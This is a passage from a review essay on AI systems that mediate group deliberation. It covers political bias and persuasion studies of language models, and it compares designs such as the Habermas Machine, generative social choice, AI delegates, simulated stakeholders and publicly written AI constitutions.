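A single coefficient can also miss biases that cancel out across questions. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with US voters, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices, and found that a model with a moderate average may be strongly partisan on particular topics. Mistral Large, for example, was liberal on health care, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. A mediator with a similar mix of biases could push groups to the left on one question and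 to the right on another while its average bias stayed near zero. Checking each of the assembly's nine questions separately would test for this, but with very little data per question.

### Framing and omission

A mediator could also influence people even when the position in its statement exactly matches the group's balance of opinion. For example, the statement might recommend lowering the voting age to 16 and acknowledge that some members disagree, but give three reasons for the change and only the weakest reason against it. It might also frame the question as one of fairness to young workers when half the group had written about political knowledge.

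Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes measures that could catch some of this. One of them, called erasure, penalises a statement for leaving out important criticisms:

erasure = Σ salience(x) · (1 − similarity between x and the closest clause of the statement),

where the sum covers every criticism x that people have marked as important. If two criticisms each have a salience of 1, and the statement contains a clause with a similarity of 0.9 to the first but nothing closer than 0.3 to the second, the erasure score is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. Nearly all of it comes from the criticism that the mediator left out.

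Zaghouani also proposes removing one person's contribution and generating the statement again. If the statement stays the same, that person probably had no influence on it, even if its wording resembles theirs. The Habermas Machine's output is partly random, so researchers would need to repeat this many times to separate the person's influence from random variation.

These measures are proposals, and similarity scores may not distinguish a shared idea from a shared topic. Zaghouani suggests flagging a cluster of opinions as under-represented when its best match in the statement scores below 0.7, but adds that researchers should check this threshold against human judgment. Schaeffer and colleagues, using a different embedding model, found that two answers expressing different ideas about the same topic typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. A statement might therefore pass just by discussing the same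 topic. None of the measures would detect a statement that reports everyone's arguments but makes one side sound more reasonable, so people from both sides would have to read the statement to check for this.

### Which way models lean

Without a strong bias test, one check is to compare the machine's likely leanings with the direction of the shifts. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, in up to six languages. Each model then received its own description in a new conversation and rated how positively it portrayed the person. The researchers tagged each figure with the causes that person was known for, so they could compare the models without directly asking for the models' opinions.

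Chinese models working in Chinese rated Soviet and Chinese leaders more highly than US models working in English did, while the US models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians more highly. Among US models, Google's Gemini was notably favourable to people associated with equality, inclusion and sustainability, and xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance.

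If the Habermas Machine had the same lean as Gemini, common shifts in the assembly should have gone mostly towards the progressive answer. But even shifts in that direction on all five questions would be weak evidence of bias. Five independent shifts would all go that way by chance one time in 32, and people might have reached those answers because the reasons for them were good.

Gemini is also a poor stand-in for the Habermas Machine. Buyl and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini in late 2024, whereas the Habermas Machine ran on the older Chinchilla, and two models from the same developer may not lean the same way. The paper's title is stronger than its evidence here, because Buyl and colleagues didn't measure the creators' own views and say they didn't try to identify what caused the differences. They also avoid calling any model biased because, they argue, there is no neutral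 position to measure from.

Fine-tuning seems to have a large effect on models' political leanings. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three pretrained models with their fine-tuned versions on a scale where self-described strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about 4. Most of the pretrained models scored near the centre. Fine-tuning moved all three left by 1.0 to 3.4 points, and they ended near the strong Democrats. *Large Means Left* (2025), which found left-leaning answers to German election questions, especially from larger models, instead suggests the training data as a likely source. Aldahoul and colleagues have better evidence because they compared the same models before and after fine-tuning, although they tested only three model families.

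Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the Habermas Machine's writing model was fine-tuned to imitate group statements that participants had rated highly. This could have shifted its output towards those participants' views or only towards the writing style they preferred, and the studies of chatbots don't show which.

A model's political leaning also depends on its task. When Aldahoul and colleagues asked models to vote on bills as members of Congress, GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative and Phi 3.5 MoE among the most liberal. Their positions reversed when the models answered a survey as ordinary voters. Neither task is therefore a safe basis for predicting how a model would behave as a mediator.

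In ordinary conversations the differences look smaller. Aldahoul and colleagues gave five other models 883 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT, and had three further models judge the answers. The judges called 64 to 81 per cent of each model's answers neutral, and the rest were more often liberal than conservative. The judges agreed only modestly. All three rated answers by a model from their own company, because they also judged the original ChatGPT answers, although the paper says the judges came from other laboratories.

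### Whether a leaning moves people

Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether a model's political leaning affects people's opinions. They asked 1,523 people in the United States to consider proposals on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. For each topic, the researchers chose models that had given relatively conservative or relatively liberal answers. They told some models to argue for their assigned side and others only to stay on topic. Some participants chatted with one of these models for three minutes and then said whether they supported or opposed the proposal. Others talked to a model told to present both sides, or answered without a conversation.

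| Comparison | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations together | 1.48 (1.28 to 1.72) | 3.5 points |
| Models left to talk naturally | 0.98 (0.82 to 1.17) | −0.2 points |
| Told to argue a side, compared with natural | 3.36 (2.46 to 4.61) | 10.6 points |

An odds ratio above 1 means that participants moved towards the model's side. Models that argued for a side clearly persuaded people, in both political directions, while models that talked naturally had no detectable effect. This null result is informative because the researchers had decided in advance that an odds ratio below about 1.56 would be too small to matter, and the whole interval lies below that. The bias test for the Habermas Machine has no such threshold.

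The 3.5-point average, which the paper compares with the effect of campaign advertising, is less useful. It mixes conversations that had a large effect with others that had none, so it depends on how many of each the researchers chose to include.

People may never have encountered the natural models' leanings, rather than resisted them. Only half of the natural conversations ended on the side the model had favoured in the earlier tests, compared with 60 per cent when the model had been told to argue for that side. A leaning that appears in a model's one-word survey answer may hardly appear when the model explains a tax proposal to somebody.

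*Beyond Western Politics* (2025) describes another experiment, by Fisher and colleagues, in which people who interacted with a politically slanted model tended to adopt opinions and make decisions that matched its slant. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 participants, models tried to talk people out of misconceptions and were less persuasive when the researchers had warned people that the model was biased against their party. The warning had a strong effect in four topic areas and almost none in two.

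The Habermas Machine was not instructed to argue for a side, so the natural conversations are the closer comparison, and they are mildly reassuring. But a slant could be more effective in a group statement than in a chatbot's answer, because the statement is written in the group's name and members have helped to choose and revise it. People may be less wary of a text that seems to come from four fellow citizens than of a company's chatbot. However, group members can criticise a slanted draft or rank it last, while Aldahoul's participants had no comparable way to change what the model said.

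Neither study shows how long the changes last. Aldahoul and colleagues recorded opinions right after one short conversation. They expect the effect to fade, but note that consulting the same assistant every day might renew it.

Nobody appears to have tested a deliberately slanted mediator on groups of people. Researchers could build two versions of the Habermas Machine, one slanted towards each side of a question, and give both the same set of opinions. Any difference between the groups' final positions would show how far a mediator can move people before they object. If only some of the groups wrote critiques, researchers could also test whether critiques protect against the slant.

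A cheaper check, with no new participants, could use the questions and data that DeepMind has published. There seems to be no independent re-analysis of them so far. The check would compare groups that split four to one in favour on a question with groups that split four to one against on the same question. An even-handed mediator should give the lone opponent in the first kind of group about as much weight as the lone supporter in the second, and should persuade them about equally often. If lone opponents of lowering the voting age to 16 regularly changed their minds and lone supporters regularly did not, the next step would be to read the statements they had been given.

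## AI support for deliberation without a single consensus statement

The Habermas Machine produces one statement for the group, so a lone opponent of letting 16-year-olds vote can lose out. Several other designs leave more room for disagreement. Some help people prepare for a discussion and leave the outcome to them. Others publish several conflicting statements or report that the parties didn't agree.

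### Reflecting with an AI before a discussion

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, proposed an "AI Reflector" that would help people think through their opinions and would then summarise their common ground and irreconcilable tensions. In October 2026, Revel and other researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested the reflection part of this idea in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. Their experiment placed 1,173 people in the United States in 391 groups of three.

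Each participant read a neutral briefing on one policy and rated it from 1 to 7. The policies were ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people on Medicaid to work or study, and letting police use live facial recognition in public. Participants then spent seven minutes preparing in one of three ways. Some chatted with an AI about their opinion. Others answered three written questions alone, about the main reason for their opinion, what they knew versus only assumed, and how an opponent might argue. The rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes with two people who had prepared the same way.

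The AI covered the same three questions as the written exercise, but it could respond to what a person said. Its system prompt prohibited it from persuading, praising or criticising people, or trying to make their views less extreme. One participant supported the Medicaid requirement because he thought people who receive help should contribute to society. When the AI asked how the rule would work in practice, he admitted he couldn't say. In the group discussion, he defended the principle but said applying it might cause several problems.

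### How much the discussions improved

The researchers scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, a measure based on Habermas's ideas about fair discussion. A language model rated each relevant message on seven points: whether it responds to others, how fully it justifies its claims, whose interests it appeals to, how respectfully it treats affected groups, other people's proposals and counterarguments (each rated separately), and whether it looks for common ground. "I'm against it" scores zero for justification, while a message with two complete arguments scores the maximum of three. A group's score is the average of its relevant messages' total scores.

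Groups that prepared with the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that reflected alone. The first difference means about 62 per cent of the AI-prepared groups did better than the median video group. Reflecting alone made no detectable difference.

The gain over the video held up in every version of the analysis, but the gain over unaided reflection is less certain. It fell just short of significance (p = 0.054) when the researchers weighted group members equally instead of giving more weight to those who talked more.

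They also report that the benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed at the start. That is plausible, but only 88 groups lacked opposing views, and the interval for those groups is wide enough to include the gain found in the others. Most of the 88 groups discussed public broadcasting, so the comparison is also partly between topics.

A bigger concern is that the same model, Gemma 4, guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so it may have favoured participants who had picked up its way of arguing. A second Google model gave the groups similar scores, and human raters' total scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.70 on a sample of 108 messages. On respect for affected groups, however, the correlation was only 0.05. Having people score a larger set of discussions, without knowing how the groups had prepared, would show whether they also see the improvement.

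It is also unclear which part of the chat helped. The AI ended by summarising each participant's view, which gave them something ready to say. More participants also looked up outside information, sometimes because the AI had suggested a search. A seven-minute conversation with another person might have worked as well.

### Whether opinions changed or narrowed

| Measure | Video | Reflected alone | Reflected with AI |
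|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating while preparing | 17.4% | 23.0% | 30.1% |
| Average change over the whole study | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Narrowing of the group's range during discussion | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Rise in extremity during discussion, one-sided groups | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The better discussions didn't change people's opinions more. Participants who used the AI were more likely to reconsider while preparing, but those who had watched the video caught up during the discussion. One participant strongly opposed facial recognition at all three points in the study, but after talking to the AI, she acknowledged to her group that it could help to find criminals and missing people. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their result, so it may not be typical.

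The paper tests whether the range of opinion within groups narrowed in each condition, but not whether the amount of narrowing differed between conditions. Measurement also starts after the preparation, so it leaves out any narrowing or widening that the AI caused.

In groups without opposing views, people became more extreme regardless of how they had prepared. The increase was smaller after AI-guided reflection, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Reflecting with an AI therefore doesn't seem to replace having someone in the group who disagrees.

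The researchers measured the spread of ratings but not the variety of reasons. Three people who each spend seven minutes with the same model might bring more similar arguments to the discussion, even if they disagree as much as before. Researchers could use the transcripts to check this.

### Several statements instead of one

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a model to produce a slate, or set, of statements that represents the range of views in a population. The statements may contradict one another. The slate should satisfy balanced justified representation, a condition that protects any like-minded group that is large enough.

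Suppose there are n people and k statements, and u_i(s) is how well statement s captures person i's view. Each statement is matched with an equal share of the people, n/k of them, give or take rounding. Let m(i) be the statement matched with person i. The slate meets the condition if the matching can be done so that there is no group S of at least n/k people, statement a and rating t for which

u_i(a) ≥ t and u_i(m(i)) < t for every person i in S.

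If a group is big enough to deserve a statement and all its members would rate the same statement at t or higher, at least one of them must be given a statement they rate at t or higher.

When five statements represent 100 people, a group needs 20 members to have a claim to one. Suppose 20 residents want to keep the voting age at 18 and would each rate the statement "Keep it at 18, because younger voters would copy their parents" at least 5 on a scale from 0 to 6. The other 80 want to lower it to 16. If all five statements recommend 16 and the 20 opponents rate the ones they are matched with at 0 or 1, the slate breaks the condition. Replacing one of the five with the opponents' statement and matching the opponents with it would meet their claim.

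A group of 19 would have no such claim. The condition is also satisfied once one of the 20 receives a statement she rates at 5, even if the other 19 don't. The opponents also need a statement that they all like. If half of them cared about political knowledge and half about parental influence, they might agree only on a vaguer text they would each rate at 3, and they would then have a claim only to a statement rated at 3.

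To build the slate, the process finds the statement whose twentieth-highest rating is as high as possible, matches it with the 20 people who rate it highest, sets them aside and repeats the search among the rest. This works because all 20 opponents are still available when the process first matches one of them with a statement. At that point it could choose "Keep it at 18", which all 20 rate at 5 or higher. Any statement it chooses instead must have a twentieth-highest rating of at least 5, so everyone matched with it, including that opponent, rates it at 5 or higher.

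The proof assumes that the model predicts every rating correctly and finds the best possible statement. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), allows for errors. The guarantee then weakens gradually, so a group may have to be larger, or its alternative better by a wider margin, before it has a claim. The paper also replaces the fixed number of statements with a word limit, so that a view held by nine people in ten gets about nine-tenths of the words. Without this rule, a slate could give equal space to that view and the minority's.

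### The trial on abortion policy

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents to write about abortion and had GPT-4o produce five statements from their answers. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 of them with each statement so that people's average rating of their matched statement was as high as possible.

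Of these people, 84 said that their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". These ratings are high, given that abortion is one of the most divisive questions in US politics. However, the procedure may have contributed only a little to them. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked for five representative statements, 78 people chose one of the top two ratings. People differ on abortion in fairly familiar ways, so a model may be able to identify the main positions without much help. The researchers also used these same ratings to match people to statements, which made both results look better than random assignment would have.

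The researchers tested each slate by looking for groups that would have preferred a statement from the other slate. The largest such group had five members when they tested their own slate and nine when they tested the simpler one, both well below the 20 needed for a violation. The results are encouraging for both slates, but the test covered only five alternatives to each, while the guarantee covers every possible statement.

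Flechtner objects that the approach depends on models predicting what people will think of new statements, and that they do this poorly on contested topics. The abortion data are partial evidence against this. Given a participant's written answers and four of her ratings, GPT-4o predicted the fifth with an average error of 0.93 points on the scale from 0 to 6. When two ratings differed, it ordered them correctly 87 per cent of the time. Models that must guess a person's views from a short description may well do worse.

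### Delegates for people who are absent

Writing an opinion and rating other people's opinions both take time. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI delegates deliberate for their users. Each delegate interviews its user and keeps notes. At regular intervals it looks for open discussions, joins those where it judges its notes sufficient, and writes an opinion on the user's behalf. It can also propose a group statement, and it ranks the statements that other delegates have proposed. The site picks the winner with the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does. It therefore still produces a single consensus statement, but users can correct their delegate's notes, opinion or ranking at any time, and the site then recalculates the winner.

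Only 8 of the 91 users whose delegates ran on the site had ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked, even though the site emails them an action to review each week.

The delegates' opinions also resembled one another. Within a discussion, opinions that delegates wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745 (1 is the closest match), compared with 0.649 when the delegate had first interviewed its user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with "Technical safety governance is". Delegates with longer notes didn't write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's default position on a topic overrides the information it has about the user, which would be a form of inherited bias. The evidence is limited because only 33 opinions came from interviews, and users who agree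 to an interview may already have more distinctive views.

They also compared ten ways of producing the final statement and concluded that a statement can't be both representative and specific enough to act on. That conclusion depends on which model judged the results, and no users took part in the judging. GPT-5.4 Mini judged that a statement written from one prompt asking for specific proposals represented the delegates badly, while Claude Haiku 4.5 judged it almost as representative as the site's usual winner and much easier to act on.

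### Whether delegates are faithful

Low and colleagues acknowledge that variety is only a rough sign of faithfulness, since people who agree should have delegates that agree. A direct test would ask users to write and rank for themselves before they see anything, and would then compare the results with what their delegates did. Nobody appears to have done this on Habermolt.

Low and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Jarrett and others defined a faithful delegate as one that leads the group to the same outcome as the person it represents would have. Jarrett and others found that fine-tuned models could approximate this. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) reviews evidence that models predict majority groups better than minorities and can caricature the groups they portray, but that detailed personal information reduces these problems.

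Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, had an AI interview 90 people about the minimum wage and about whether companies should hire domestic applicants first. From the transcripts, a model predicted how each person had voted on two proposals and was right 82 per cent of the time. If five delegates were each that accurate and their errors were independent, all five would vote correctly only 37 per cent of the time. Some of the accuracy may come from lopsided opinions. Votes on a minimum wage of 30 dollars an hour, for example, might be easy to predict if most people oppose it.

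Agora uses the predictions to teach people rather than to replace human participants. A user drafts a policy, sees its predicted support, and can listen to clips of interviewees explaining their experiences. In an experiment with 44 students, those who could hear the interviewees' reasons reported understanding other perspectives better than those who saw only the predicted support, and the policies they wrote acknowledged more viewpoints. The interviewees never voted on the revised policies, so the students may have been learning to raise predicted support rather than actual support.

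All these tests measure a delegate's faithfulness by how well it matches what a person says she wants. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) considers a different role, in which the model acts in a person's best interests even when she would have voted otherwise. Comparing a trustee's votes with hers can't show whether it is fulfilling this role, because acting in her interests may require voting differently.

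### Simulated stakeholders that may fail to agree

*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that simulates stakeholders instead of representing real users. It is designed to show policymakers whom a policy would affect and what those people might say about it. A model first lists the stakeholders, giving each a demographic profile and a system of values. The simulated stakeholders then make proposals and attack one another's arguments under formal rules. They must quote any argument they attack, and a stakeholder who doesn't answer an objection concedes the point. The program records the exchange as a network of arguments and works out which proposals survive. If the stakeholders don't agree, it reports the disagreement as a result, with the reasons for each position and an assessment under several ethical theories or the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

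Not requiring a consensus statement removes the pressure to agree, but a simulated debate could produce artificial disagreement instead. The stakeholders differ because a model has given them different values, and real people with the same profiles might disagree less, or about something else. Simulated participants also tend to express a narrower range of views than people do unless their prompts exaggerate the differences. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues point out that the debate can't recover a perspective that was missing from the original list of stakeholders.

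Their paper describes ways of running the system on past policy debates but gives no accuracy figures or comparison with real stakeholders. They warn that its output carries the models' biases and doesn't amount to consulting the public. Researchers could test the system by interviewing the groups a policy affects and checking how many of their main objections appeared in its report.

### Constitutions written by the public

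People can also deliberate about how the models themselves should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how participants proposed rules and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis found two groups of opinion, and Anthropic kept the statements that had enough support in both.

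The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on being accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. Users found the models equally helpful and harmless, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a stereotype test. The two models had similar political leanings, which suggests that much of a model's outlook comes from sources other than its constitution. The comparison may have understated the difference, because both models were trained on the same prompts, and some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts.

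A statement needed support in both groups, so a majority made up mostly of one group wouldn't have been enough. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is therefore not quite right to object that this process amounts to a kind of majority rule. But the constitution did leave out disagreement. Participants were divided over whether an AI should put the common good before individual rights or the other way round, and neither statement was included. Anthropic also describes many choices of its own, such as inviting only people with some familiarity with AI, merging similar statements and rewriting them in a form suitable for training.

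OpenAI funded similar experiments through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which supported some of the work on generative social choice. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the projects struggled with shifting public opinion, biased selection of participants and questions on which people were polarised.

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, November 2026) proposes that constitutions for national AI models record disagreement on polarised questions, using Denmark as an example. Each provision would be settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would have a main version and one or more minority versions with equal standing, along with a record of who supported each and why. A provision would count as contested only if the disagreement survives informed discussion, concerns values rather than facts, and comes from a section of society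 rather than a few individuals. The same body would draft all the versions so that the minority versions are written as well as the main one.

How a model should act on a contested provision remains largely unresolved. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that it could present the range of views, follow the main version by default, or refer the question to a person, depending on where it is used. They haven't trained a model this way. The original Constitutional AI method drew one principle at random for each revision, so two opposed versions of a provision would push the model toward conflicting revisions.

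Their only experiment is a computer simulation of the drafting process. The constitution remained stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people acting in good faith held 75 per cent of the seats on the deliberating body. The simulation therefore assumes much of the protection it demonstrates, and it can't show whether real minorities would feel represented.

### What each design counts as success

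| Design | Success means | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| AI-guided reflection | Better reasons and more respect in discussion | 391 groups, scored mainly by a model |
| Generative social choice | No large like-minded group is left without a good statement | Ratings by a new sample of 100 |
| Habermolt | A statement that delegates rank highly and users can correct | How often users made corrections |
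| KITA AI | A clear account of who disagrees and why | None |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Principles with support in both opinion groups | Votes by about 1,000 people and ratings of the trained model |
| Living constitutions | Lasting disagreement stays in the text | None |

A design can meet its own goal but not another design's. A slate of statements can represent everyone well even if nobody reads the statements written for other people. A good discussion may leave its members just as divided as before and with nothing to publish. The Discourse Quality Index gives extra points to messages that propose a compromise, so two people who patiently establish that they can't agree wouldn't earn those points.

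None of these measures settles what should happen when a decision is due. A legislature can't work out from five statements about abortion which law to pass. Revel and Pénigaud argue that such outputs should help people orient themselves but never be binding, because a group's will doesn't exist in a fixed form that a procedure could read off. Preparing people for a discussion stays well within that limit, since they still speak and decide for themselves. Habermolt comes closer to crossing it, because it is meant to produce a position that a group can act on, and most of its users have never corrected what their delegates said for them.
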